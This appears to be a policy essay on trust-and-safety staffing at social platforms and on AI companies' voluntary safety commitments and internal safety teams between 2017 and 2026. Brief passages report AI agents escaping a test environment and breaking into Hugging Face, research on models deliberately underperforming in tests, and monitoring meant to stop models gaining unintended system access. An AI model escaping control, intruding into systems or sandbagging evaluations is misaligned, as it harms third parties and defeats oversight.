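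Advertisers were a less reliable source of pressure. Several large brands left YouTube in 2017 after their ads appeared beside extremist videos, and Google made its hiring promise later that year. In July 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Facebook agreed to an outside audit of some of its controls, but its revenue kept growing because millions of small businesses went on buying ads.

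A larger workforce did not give the staff secure authority either. Facebook had created a civic integrity team to protect elections, but broke it up in December 2020, a month after the presidential election. The company said it was integrating the work into other teams. Frances Haugen, a former member, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2021 that she stopped trusting Facebook at that point to invest what was needed to keep the platform from being dangerous. Outside pressure was still strong when the team was broken up, so the threat of regulation had increased staff numbers without protecting the team's place in the organisation.

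### Cuts at Twitter and Meta

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and laid off about half its employees a week later. Yoel Roth, then the company's head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15 percent. More cuts followed in January 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported that they affected staff who handled misinformation policy and appeals. Roth's successor, Ella Irwin, confirmed that several people had gone but denied that the cuts targeted some of the areas mentioned.

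Better figures exist because eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, demanded them from the company with a legal notice. The regulator published the company's counts in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trust-and-safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
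| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the whole company had shrunk by roughly 80 percent, from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. It therefore lost safety engineers at about the same rate as other staff, and contract moderators at a much lower rate. Musk kept the people who review posts and lost most of those who could change how the product worked, but these numbers don't support the claim that he singled out trust and safety. The median time to answer a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 to 28 for direct messages.

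Other decisions had little to do with saving money, so they are better evidence of the new owner's views than the layoffs are. Twitter dissolved its council of outside safety advisers in December 2022. It also reinstated thousands of banned accounts and, eSafety found, placed them under no additional scrutiny.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 job cuts the following March. CNBC reported that the cuts had reached trust and integrity staff and ended work on a fact-checking tool. Yet in late 2023, after losing nearly a quarter of its employees, Meta still said it had about 40,000 safety and security workers. The total may have held steady because most of those workers were contractors. About 15,000 were content reviewers, according to a company statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators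 than other apps*.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, a system like X's in which users write and rate corrections. The fact-checkers worked for outside organisations, so ending the programme did not in itself cut Meta's staff. But Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and said it would move some moderation staff from California to Texas. Together, these changes left the people who enforced the rules with less work and less influence.

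### Four causes, and perhaps a fifth

Falling revenue could explain the timing of the first cuts. Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time in 2022, when technology companies were laying off employees of every kind. But falling revenue does not explain Meta's changes in January 2025, since the company had just reported strong growth throughout 2024. At Twitter, it is hard to separate the effect of revenue on moderation from the effect of moderation on revenue. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had dropped by about half, but many advertisers had left because of his changes to moderation.

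The change of owner best explains why Twitter cut so much deeper and faster than its competitors, which faced the same advertising market and the same governments. Musk had reason to cut both because of his views on speech and because he needed cash after borrowing heavily to buy the company.

The evidence that the regulatory threat weakened is less clear. In the United States, bills to regulate platforms had been stalling for years, and no single vote ended the threat. The EU, meanwhile, adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, in the same month that Musk bought Twitter. If fear of regulation had kept the teams large, the DSA gave companies a reason to delay cuts. The fading American threat may have made cuts less risky, but it doesn't explain when they happened or why some were deeper than others.

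American political pressure is the most convincing explanation for Meta's change in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg announced it two months after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and he called the recent elections a cultural tipping point. When Trump was asked that day whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably". The change to fact-checking also applied only in the United States. However, Zuckerberg had said for years that he disliked judging political speech, so the election may have freed him to do something he already wanted to do.

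TikTok's staffing points to automation as a further cause. Its moderation workforce in the EU grew slightly until the first half of 2024 and then fell sharply, although its European audience was growing and its owner had not changed. The company has increasingly handed moderation to software. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that 91 percent of the decisions TikTok reported to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025 were fully automated. Cheaper automation would have reduced the demand for moderators even if political pressure had not changed.

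### Pressure in the opposite direction

In the economic models of regulatory threats, the worst outcome for a voluntary programme is that the threat disappears and the programme no longer saves the firm anything. Trust-and-safety staff faced a problem that the models leave out, which is that politicians began to penalise companies for having the programme.

Republicans had complained about biased moderation since at least 2018, and they gained the power to issue subpoenas when they took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023. In February a House committee questioned Roth and other former Twitter employees about the company's decision to restrict a newspaper story about Joe Biden's son. Another committee, under Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and other companies for their communications with the government about removing content. Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan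 in August 2024 that Biden administration officials had pressed Meta over posts about Covid, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

Their complaint had some basis. Moderators make many mistakes, and officials who privately pressure a company can suppress lawful speech without having to defend the decision. European figures offer some support for the first point. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' internal systems under the DSA. People presumably appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions should be much lower, but platforms still reversed about 50 million.

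The pressure then reached individual employees. On 2 December 2025 the State Department sent a cable to all US missions about applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Consular officers were to search applicants' résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking, online safety and compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They were to try to refuse anyone "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship" of protected expression in the United States. NPR also obtained the cable, according to Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025). Later that month the department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four people from groups campaigning against online hate and disinformation.

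The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (2025) argued that the policy would help Russia, Iran and China spread propaganda. The more direct effect on trust-and-safety teams is on recruitment, because a foreign engineer who wants to work in California now has a reason to avoid a job in online safety, or to describe it as something else. The cable's list also includes compliance, so it could apply to people whom a platform hired to help it obey European law. The strength of this effect depends on how many visas officers refuse, which cannot be determined from the instruction alone.

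The reversal also changes arguments inside the company. In 2018 a head of trust and safety could tell executives that a stricter rule might help avoid legislation, but by 2025 her opponents could say that the same rule might bring a subpoena. An advocate who argues from political risk can lose the argument when the politics change, even if the harm she warns about is just as serious.

### The EU disinformation code

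Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation in 2018, after the European Commission had warned that it might regulate if the results were poor. The signatories agreed to a stricter version in 2022. Twitter (now X) left the code in May 2023. Three months later, the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms, replacing the threat of regulation with law.

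By then the code could no longer prevent the law, so companies had one less reason to stay in it. Other large platforms stayed, perhaps because they expected membership to help them show compliance with the DSA. The code became part of the DSA framework in July 2025, and medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) notes that independent auditors must now check each year whether companies keep the commitments they have accepted. But companies could still choose which commitments to accept. In January 2025 TikTok declined one that would have given independent auditors access to check its reporting on disinformation and advertising revenue, according to disinfocode.eu, the code's transparency website.

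### What the Digital Services Act made compulsory

The DSA requires large platforms to offer a way to report illegal content, handle complaints about moderation decisions, assess the risks their services create and pay for an annual audit. They must also have a compliance officer who reports directly to top management and whom the company can't remove without management's approval. The Commission itself supervises the largest services, which have included ChatGPT since August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

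EU law does not set a minimum number of moderators for a platform. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed this in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025), after a member of the European Parliament asked about TikTok. She said platforms must enforce the rules diligently, have qualified staff handle complaints and devote enough resources to the job. Platforms must also publish their moderator numbers. When the first reports appeared in 2023, X had 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. A Commission official quoted in The Star's *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023) hoped that "peer pressure" would make X catch up.

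X moved further away. The table combines X's later reports with the earlier counts it gave the Australian regulator. TikTok's numbers come from its own reports, as cited in Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), The Star's *TikTok reports 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) and the trade newsletter Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

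| Date or reporting period | X, moderators worldwide | TikTok, moderators for the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 2,720 | |
| May 2023 | 2,356 | |
| Autumn 2023, first DSA reports | 2,294 | 6,125 |
| Spring 2024 | 1,849 | |
| First half of 2024 | | 6,354 |
| April to September 2024 | 1,275 | |
| Second half of 2024 | | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,059 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | | 3,738 |

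News reports often describe X's moderators as its EU staff, but X says they work on cases from around the world. The Australian figures support this, since the worldwide count for May 2023 is almost the same as the count reported for the EU a few months later. If the counts are comparable, X lost about 16 percent of its moderators between Musk's takeover and the first DSA reports, and then 54 percent of those remaining while the DSA was in force. The number of moderators at TikTok fell by 41 percent in two years. TikTok had one moderator for about every 27,000 monthly users in the EU in early 2025, and one for every 51,000 by mid-2026.

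Smaller languages had few or no moderators. X's report for April to September 2024 lists one moderator who could work in Polish, for 9.1 million monthly users in Poland. It lists none for Dutch, although X had 8.4 million users in the Netherlands.

In May 2024 the European Commission demanded internal documents from X about a fall of almost 20 percent in its number of moderators (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). According to Euronews (2024), X said in its defence that automated tools worked better than people and that it had hired more staff to disrupt threats. Automated tools may work better for spam, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do for hate speech. Trujillo and colleagues found that X labelled nearly all its moderation decisions as not automated even though it made them almost instantly. X's median delay in sending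 decisions to the public database was 31 days, and every platform they examined had problems with data quality.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading users with its blue verification badge, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these grounds concerned staffing. X challenged the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the challenge. X still had to submit a plan for transparency and researchers' access. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)). The only other DSA fines by late 2026 were against two online marketplaces, Temu and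 AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

Enforcement has had clearer effects on specific functions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission bound Meta to a set of promises about Facebook and Instagram. Users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and to attach evidence when they appeal a decision. Meta has four months to make the changes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta needs staff to read those appeals, but the law lets the company decide how many.

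Legal duties thus preserved functions that the threat of regulation alone had not secured, but they did not preserve the size of the teams. The DSA may still have prevented deeper cuts, but there are no staffing figures for a Europe without it to compare against. Germany's older law suggests why the DSA did so little for headcount. A company generally needs enough people on shift to meet that law's 24-hour deadline, whereas it can claim to be diligent under the DSA with half the staff and better software. The vague standard that strengthened American privacy officers did not help moderators in the same way, because companies valued the officers for their judgment and employed most moderators to handle a large volume of work.

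Meta is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it had the same owner and revenue on both sides of the Atlantic. It ended fact-checking in the United States, but by mid-2026 it had not brought Community Notes to the European Economic Area, according to medienmanager's report on a Meta filing. European law probably contributed to the delay. But in 2025 Meta also kept its fact-checkers in countries such as India that have no equivalent of the DSA, so some of the difference may only be that Meta changed course first where the political pressure was greatest.

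## AI companies' voluntary commitments from 2023 to 2026

AI developers began making safety promises to the US government in 2023, before the United States or the European Union had a law written for their most capable models. On 21 July, seven companies signed voluntary commitments brokered by the White House. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

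### The eight promises of 2023

The companies promised to:

1. test their models, with help from outsiders, for dangers such as assistance with weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
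5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do;
7. study risks to society and "empower" their trust-and-safety teams;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The first version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so it did not cover a new model that was only as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best. One narrower exception, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), meant companies did not have to watermark sound that listeners would readily recognise as artificial, such as an AI assistant's default voice.

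The companies made their commitments while facing a clear threat of regulation. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the July announcement also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated both plans and called the commitments a bridge to government action. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

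On paper, then, the companies were not offering the promises as a substitute for a law. They may still have hoped to influence a future law, since an official drafting rules on testing would probably start from tests that companies already ran. They may also have been preparing for an order they expected regardless. Some of the promises also required little new work. OpenAI, for example, had already brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The text doesn't show which motive mattered most. It also didn't mention enforcement. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted in July 2023 that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

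### What the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how much the 16 companies had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76 percent of them. The whole team settled the disagreements.

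The average score was 53 percent in the published results and 52 percent in a first preprint. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's existing business better. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

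Security of model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The published results section gives 22.9 percent, which is impossible because no company met more than two of the three indicators, so with 11 zeros the average could not exceed 21 percent.) A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reason to keep security arrangements secret. Some of the 11 also mostly don't develop models. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company disclosed something, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

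Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies received points if they made no audio or image models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models for risk assessments.

One indicator, on empowering trust-and-safety teams, bears directly on internal advocates. To earn the point, a company had to identify its team publicly and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did. They had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Inflection earned the point despite scoring 37 percent overall, and OpenAI, which ranked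 first, did not earn it, so a company's general openness was a poor guide to whether it documented its safety staff's authority.

The rubric measures what companies had disclosed by one date, not how they behaved. A company could keep every promise privately and score badly, or publish good documents in 2024 and ignore them in 2025. The study therefore can't show whether companies kept their promises less well over time. It is still a useful baseline because the researchers stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Applying the same rubric to later documents could show which disclosures had disappeared, but not why.

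### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Documents that companies have revised are a better place to look for weakened commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frontier safety frameworks that would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024), they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

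The promise was stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds. Critics of the earlier summit at Bletchley Park had already objected to this kind of arrangement. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2024), some of the summit's participants argued that enforceable mandates had a better record than voluntary measures.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all published frameworks by the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft, missed its own deadline for the final version and completed it in August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have prompted them. But it turned company policies into promises to governments, which should have made the policies more embarrassing to weaken.

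#### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and sets conditions for models that reach each one. The December 2023 version tracked four kinds of danger, including a model's ability to persuade people. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through its usage rules and instructions for model behavior. It also added a clause saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

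OpenAI said the revision sharpened its focus on severe harms and responded to faster releases. The reason for the new clause was competition, and the company did not cite the political climate. OpenAI's competitors had become much stronger since 2023, which would explain a clause about competitors more directly than a weaker regulatory threat would. The timing would also fit a weaker threat, since Trump had revoked Biden's order three months earlier.

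The revision strengthened other parts of the framework. OpenAI added research areas, such as whether a model might deliberately underperform in tests, and said it would document the safeguards for dangerous models in separate reports for its internal reviewers. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated an agent built into ChatGPT as highly capable in biology and applied the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI would probably have avoided that classification if it had considered the framework to be only for show.

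#### Anthropic's version 3.0

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and put the most demanding safeguards in the second group.

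Anthropic cited the political climate as one of its reasons, saying that governments had moved slowly and that American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could hardly meet the highest security standards without help from others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone while competitors continued.

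This is the clearest admission by a frontier developer that a missing law influenced a voluntary rule. Anthropic's argument concerns free riding. A law would have made competitors bear the same costs, and as the prospect of one receded, a pause became more likely to lose Anthropic its position without making the world safer. The firm in the economic models drops its programme for a different reason, which is that there is no longer a law to forestall. A company could make Anthropic's argument because it sincerely wanted regulation, or because it wanted to keep training and found politics a convenient excuse. Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast, which made a pause more expensive whatever happened in Washington.

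How much the public lost is also uncertain. Anthropic had never publicly invoked the pause, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge when doing so went against its interests. The old wording was closer to the Seoul promise and at least gave employees and outsiders something definite to hold the company to. A developer that continues because its competitors do may end up training a model whose risks it once defined as intolerable. Because it sets its own threshold, it can avoid an outright breach by redefining "intolerable".

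Anthropic also took on new duties in version 3.0, promising regular risk reports on its models, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals against which it would grade itself. These duties are much less demanding than a pause, but they are easier to check.

Anthropic had also kept an important earlier promise while the threat of federal regulation was weak. In May 2025 it applied its next tier of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included tighter security for the weights and filters that blocked dangerous requests. Earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard to exclude some sophisticated insiders. Even so, the company took on a real burden that the US government was not asking it to accept.

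Both companies kept testing models and applying safeguards after January 2025, so the revisions don't show a general collapse. The companies weakened the promise that would have cost them the most, which was to hold back regardless of competitors. By 2026, a California law had begun to require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, so Anthropic could rewrite its framework but could not lawfully drop it.

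### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
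2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor and oversees both.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the committee is to enforce any repairs. A company that does none of this faces no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On legislation, the accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

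The accord has an auditor, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had criticised those for lacking any way to monitor whether companies carried them out. But they also wanted precise promises and evidence the public could check. The accord asks for "robust" controls without defining the word, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The second layer expects companies to empower the internal team. The 2023 commitments expected much the same for trust-and-safety teams, and only two of 16 companies had been able to document that they did this.

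#### Why the companies signed

Congress was discussing stricter rules at the time. Two weeks before the signing, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposal to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, contained many of the principles the accord later adopted. Companies that feared either bill had a reason to sign a milder accord first.

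Forestalling legislation is only one of several plausible motives. In July AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the companies needed to reassure customers and investors. The president also opposed legislation and wanted an agreement he could announce. Refusing him may have been risky, because an administration can hurt a developer without any new law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions export controls that the government had used against Anthropic's models. If the companies feared these existing powers more than a new law, a change in the prospects for legislation would not necessarily change their behaviour.

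#### Defenders and critics

Cato gives the fullest defence of voluntary commitments. It argues that developers know their systems better than legislators do, and that a voluntary agreement is easier to revise than a statute when the technology changes. Companies can also choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Regular audits may reveal a faulty process before it causes harm, and Cato argues that their records would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also expects the commitments to have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise.

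That last point makes it harder to call the accord purely voluntary, and Cato is uneasy about it. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution or what sanctions the government may use. Officials might therefore need little justification to punish a company they disliked. New developers have not signed the accord, and smaller ones had no say in rules that courts may come to treat as the industry's standard.

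Other critics object mainly that the accord leaves incentives unchanged. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation because competition drives developers to take risks that fall on the public. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, calls self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation". It argues that the law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested because insurance or compensation can usually make good the damage a company does. Nobody can compensate for a catastrophe, so the state has to be able to stop the activity beforehand. The article adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. A company with such commitments would find it hard to pause even if its own safety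 researchers recommended it.

The two sides disagree more about what happens after an audit finds a serious problem than about audits themselves. Cato's flexible system works if a board committee acts on an alarming report. But if the committee decides that a delay would cost too much, no outsider can overrule it under the accord, and the public may never learn that the report existed. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for faults that a company can repair cheaply.

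The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could reduce free riding because each company could see what the others were doing. But Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Maxwell and colleagues advise competition authorities to let polluters agree on limits. That advice would apply to AI companies too, but it would be harder to follow because an agreement to delay a model restricts the product itself as well as its harmful side effects.

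### What the signatories have done since

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. After its first meeting in October, its chairman, Jay Clayton, said it had agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The article is partisan and relies on his television interview.

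The commitments gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* includes the White House's summary. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

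These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but more so for some layers than for others. Hiring an auditor is a new step that outsiders can verify. Forming a team may mean little, because many developers already had internal safety teams and could meet the deadline by renaming one. A committee can also meet on time without receiving anything that would lead it to delay a product.

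Anthropic, one of the signatories, has meanwhile sent members of Congress a draft bill that would apply only to the largest developers, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

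The draft bill is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic signed the accord only to avoid legislation. It would bind Anthropic's largest competitors too, which fits the company's complaint in February that it could not hold back alone. But it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. A company could therefore support the bill partly to prevent other laws it would like less.

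## Safety teams inside frontier AI companies from 2023 to 2026

If regulatory threats strengthen internal advocates, safety staff at frontier AI developers should have gained budget, access or authority when a law looked likely and lost some when it didn't. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI because so many of its disputes over safety have become public. It may therefore not apply to developers whose staff complain or leave more quietly.

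### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on OpenAI's board, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

The regulatory threat was growing that month but still vague. The White House was negotiating the first voluntary commitments, and the EU was still debating its AI Act. The promise fits the idea that regulatory threats help safety staff. But OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google for researchers who cared about safety, and Sutskever was powerful enough to ask for a lot.

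Because the promise covered only computing power OpenAI already had, the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total quadrupled, 20 percent of the old amount would be 5 percent of the new one. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised 20 percent.

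Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company dissolved their team within days. Leike wrote that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products", according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*.

The threat of regulation was much stronger in May 2024 than when OpenAI made the promise. Biden's executive order was in force. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, was pending, and the state Senate passed it on 21 May, four days after news broke that OpenAI had closed the team. On the same day, EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitment to hold back models that posed intolerable risks. OpenAI closed a prominent safety team and made its strictest safety commitment within a week, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between the threat of regulation and the standing of safety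 staff.

A power struggle better explains the team's fall. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board majority that voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Sutskever lost his board seat and reportedly never resumed his duties, so the team lost its most powerful sponsor. Serving ChatGPT's customers also took more and more chips. One case can't rule out that a threat of regulation would have protected the team without the power struggle and the growing demand for chips.

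A safety team's standing may also have depended on the kind of work it did. OpenAI kept its Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, although it moved the team's head to other work in July 2024. Legislators were asking for such tests. An executive worried about a bill can show officials a test result, but research on controlling future systems may produce nothing to show for years.

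Not everyone who left blamed the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility for OpenAI's safety work and then moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said that OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for it. His account and Leike's may both be accurate, since the two men led different teams and Schulman took over after the dispute.

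### Closures and shorter tests

Safety oversight at OpenAI gained some authority in September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. OpenAI removed Altman from the board's safety committee and gave the committee the power to delay a release. This power went to directors rather than to staff. The timing is consistent with a response to the threat of regulation, but the changes may also have been a response to the departures in May, which had embarrassed the company. The committee had been reviewing OpenAI's safety practices since then.

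The governor vetoed the bill at the end of that month. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. This sequence fits the second claim, but it is weak evidence. The team's head, Miles Brundage, had decided to leave and said he wanted to publish more freely, so OpenAI may have closed the team because he was leaving.

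In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests, giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas one tester had had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. The threat of federal regulation was weak by then because Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January. State regulation was a stronger threat, and that July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision restricting state AI rules from a tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

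The weaker threat of federal regulation can't have started the trend towards shorter tests. The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into about a week in May 2024, when regulation was much more likely. Competition explains both reports, because a company that expects a rival to release a model next month has a reason to hurry whatever legislators are doing.

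The attorneys general of California and Delaware, using powers they already had, did more for OpenAI's safety committee than any of these bills. In October 2025 OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit business, and they could have sued to stop it. They obtained commitments that the board's safety committee could halt a release. This pressure differed from the prospect of a new law because OpenAI needed the two officials not to block the restructuring, and waiting would not secure that.

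### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, examine its internal records, and the researchers published a report in August.

Congress had many AI proposals but little time to consider them. In *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Duball (2026) counted 33 working days left that year when both chambers would sit. Two days later, members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, Settra (2026) reported in *The Framework Podcast*. The table lists the prospects for a federal law alongside events at the companies.

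| Date in 2026 | Prospects for a federal law | At the companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Several new bills, little time to pass them | Employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| 18 August | A Senate bill in private drafting | OpenAI announces a training pause |
| 8–10 September | The Senate bill gains momentum | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; OpenAI asks for mandatory rules |
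| 12 September | Senators still negotiating | Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators |
| 16 September | Little chance of a law before the midterm elections | |
| 25–28 September | | OpenAI pauses more work; news emerges that it has shelved a release |
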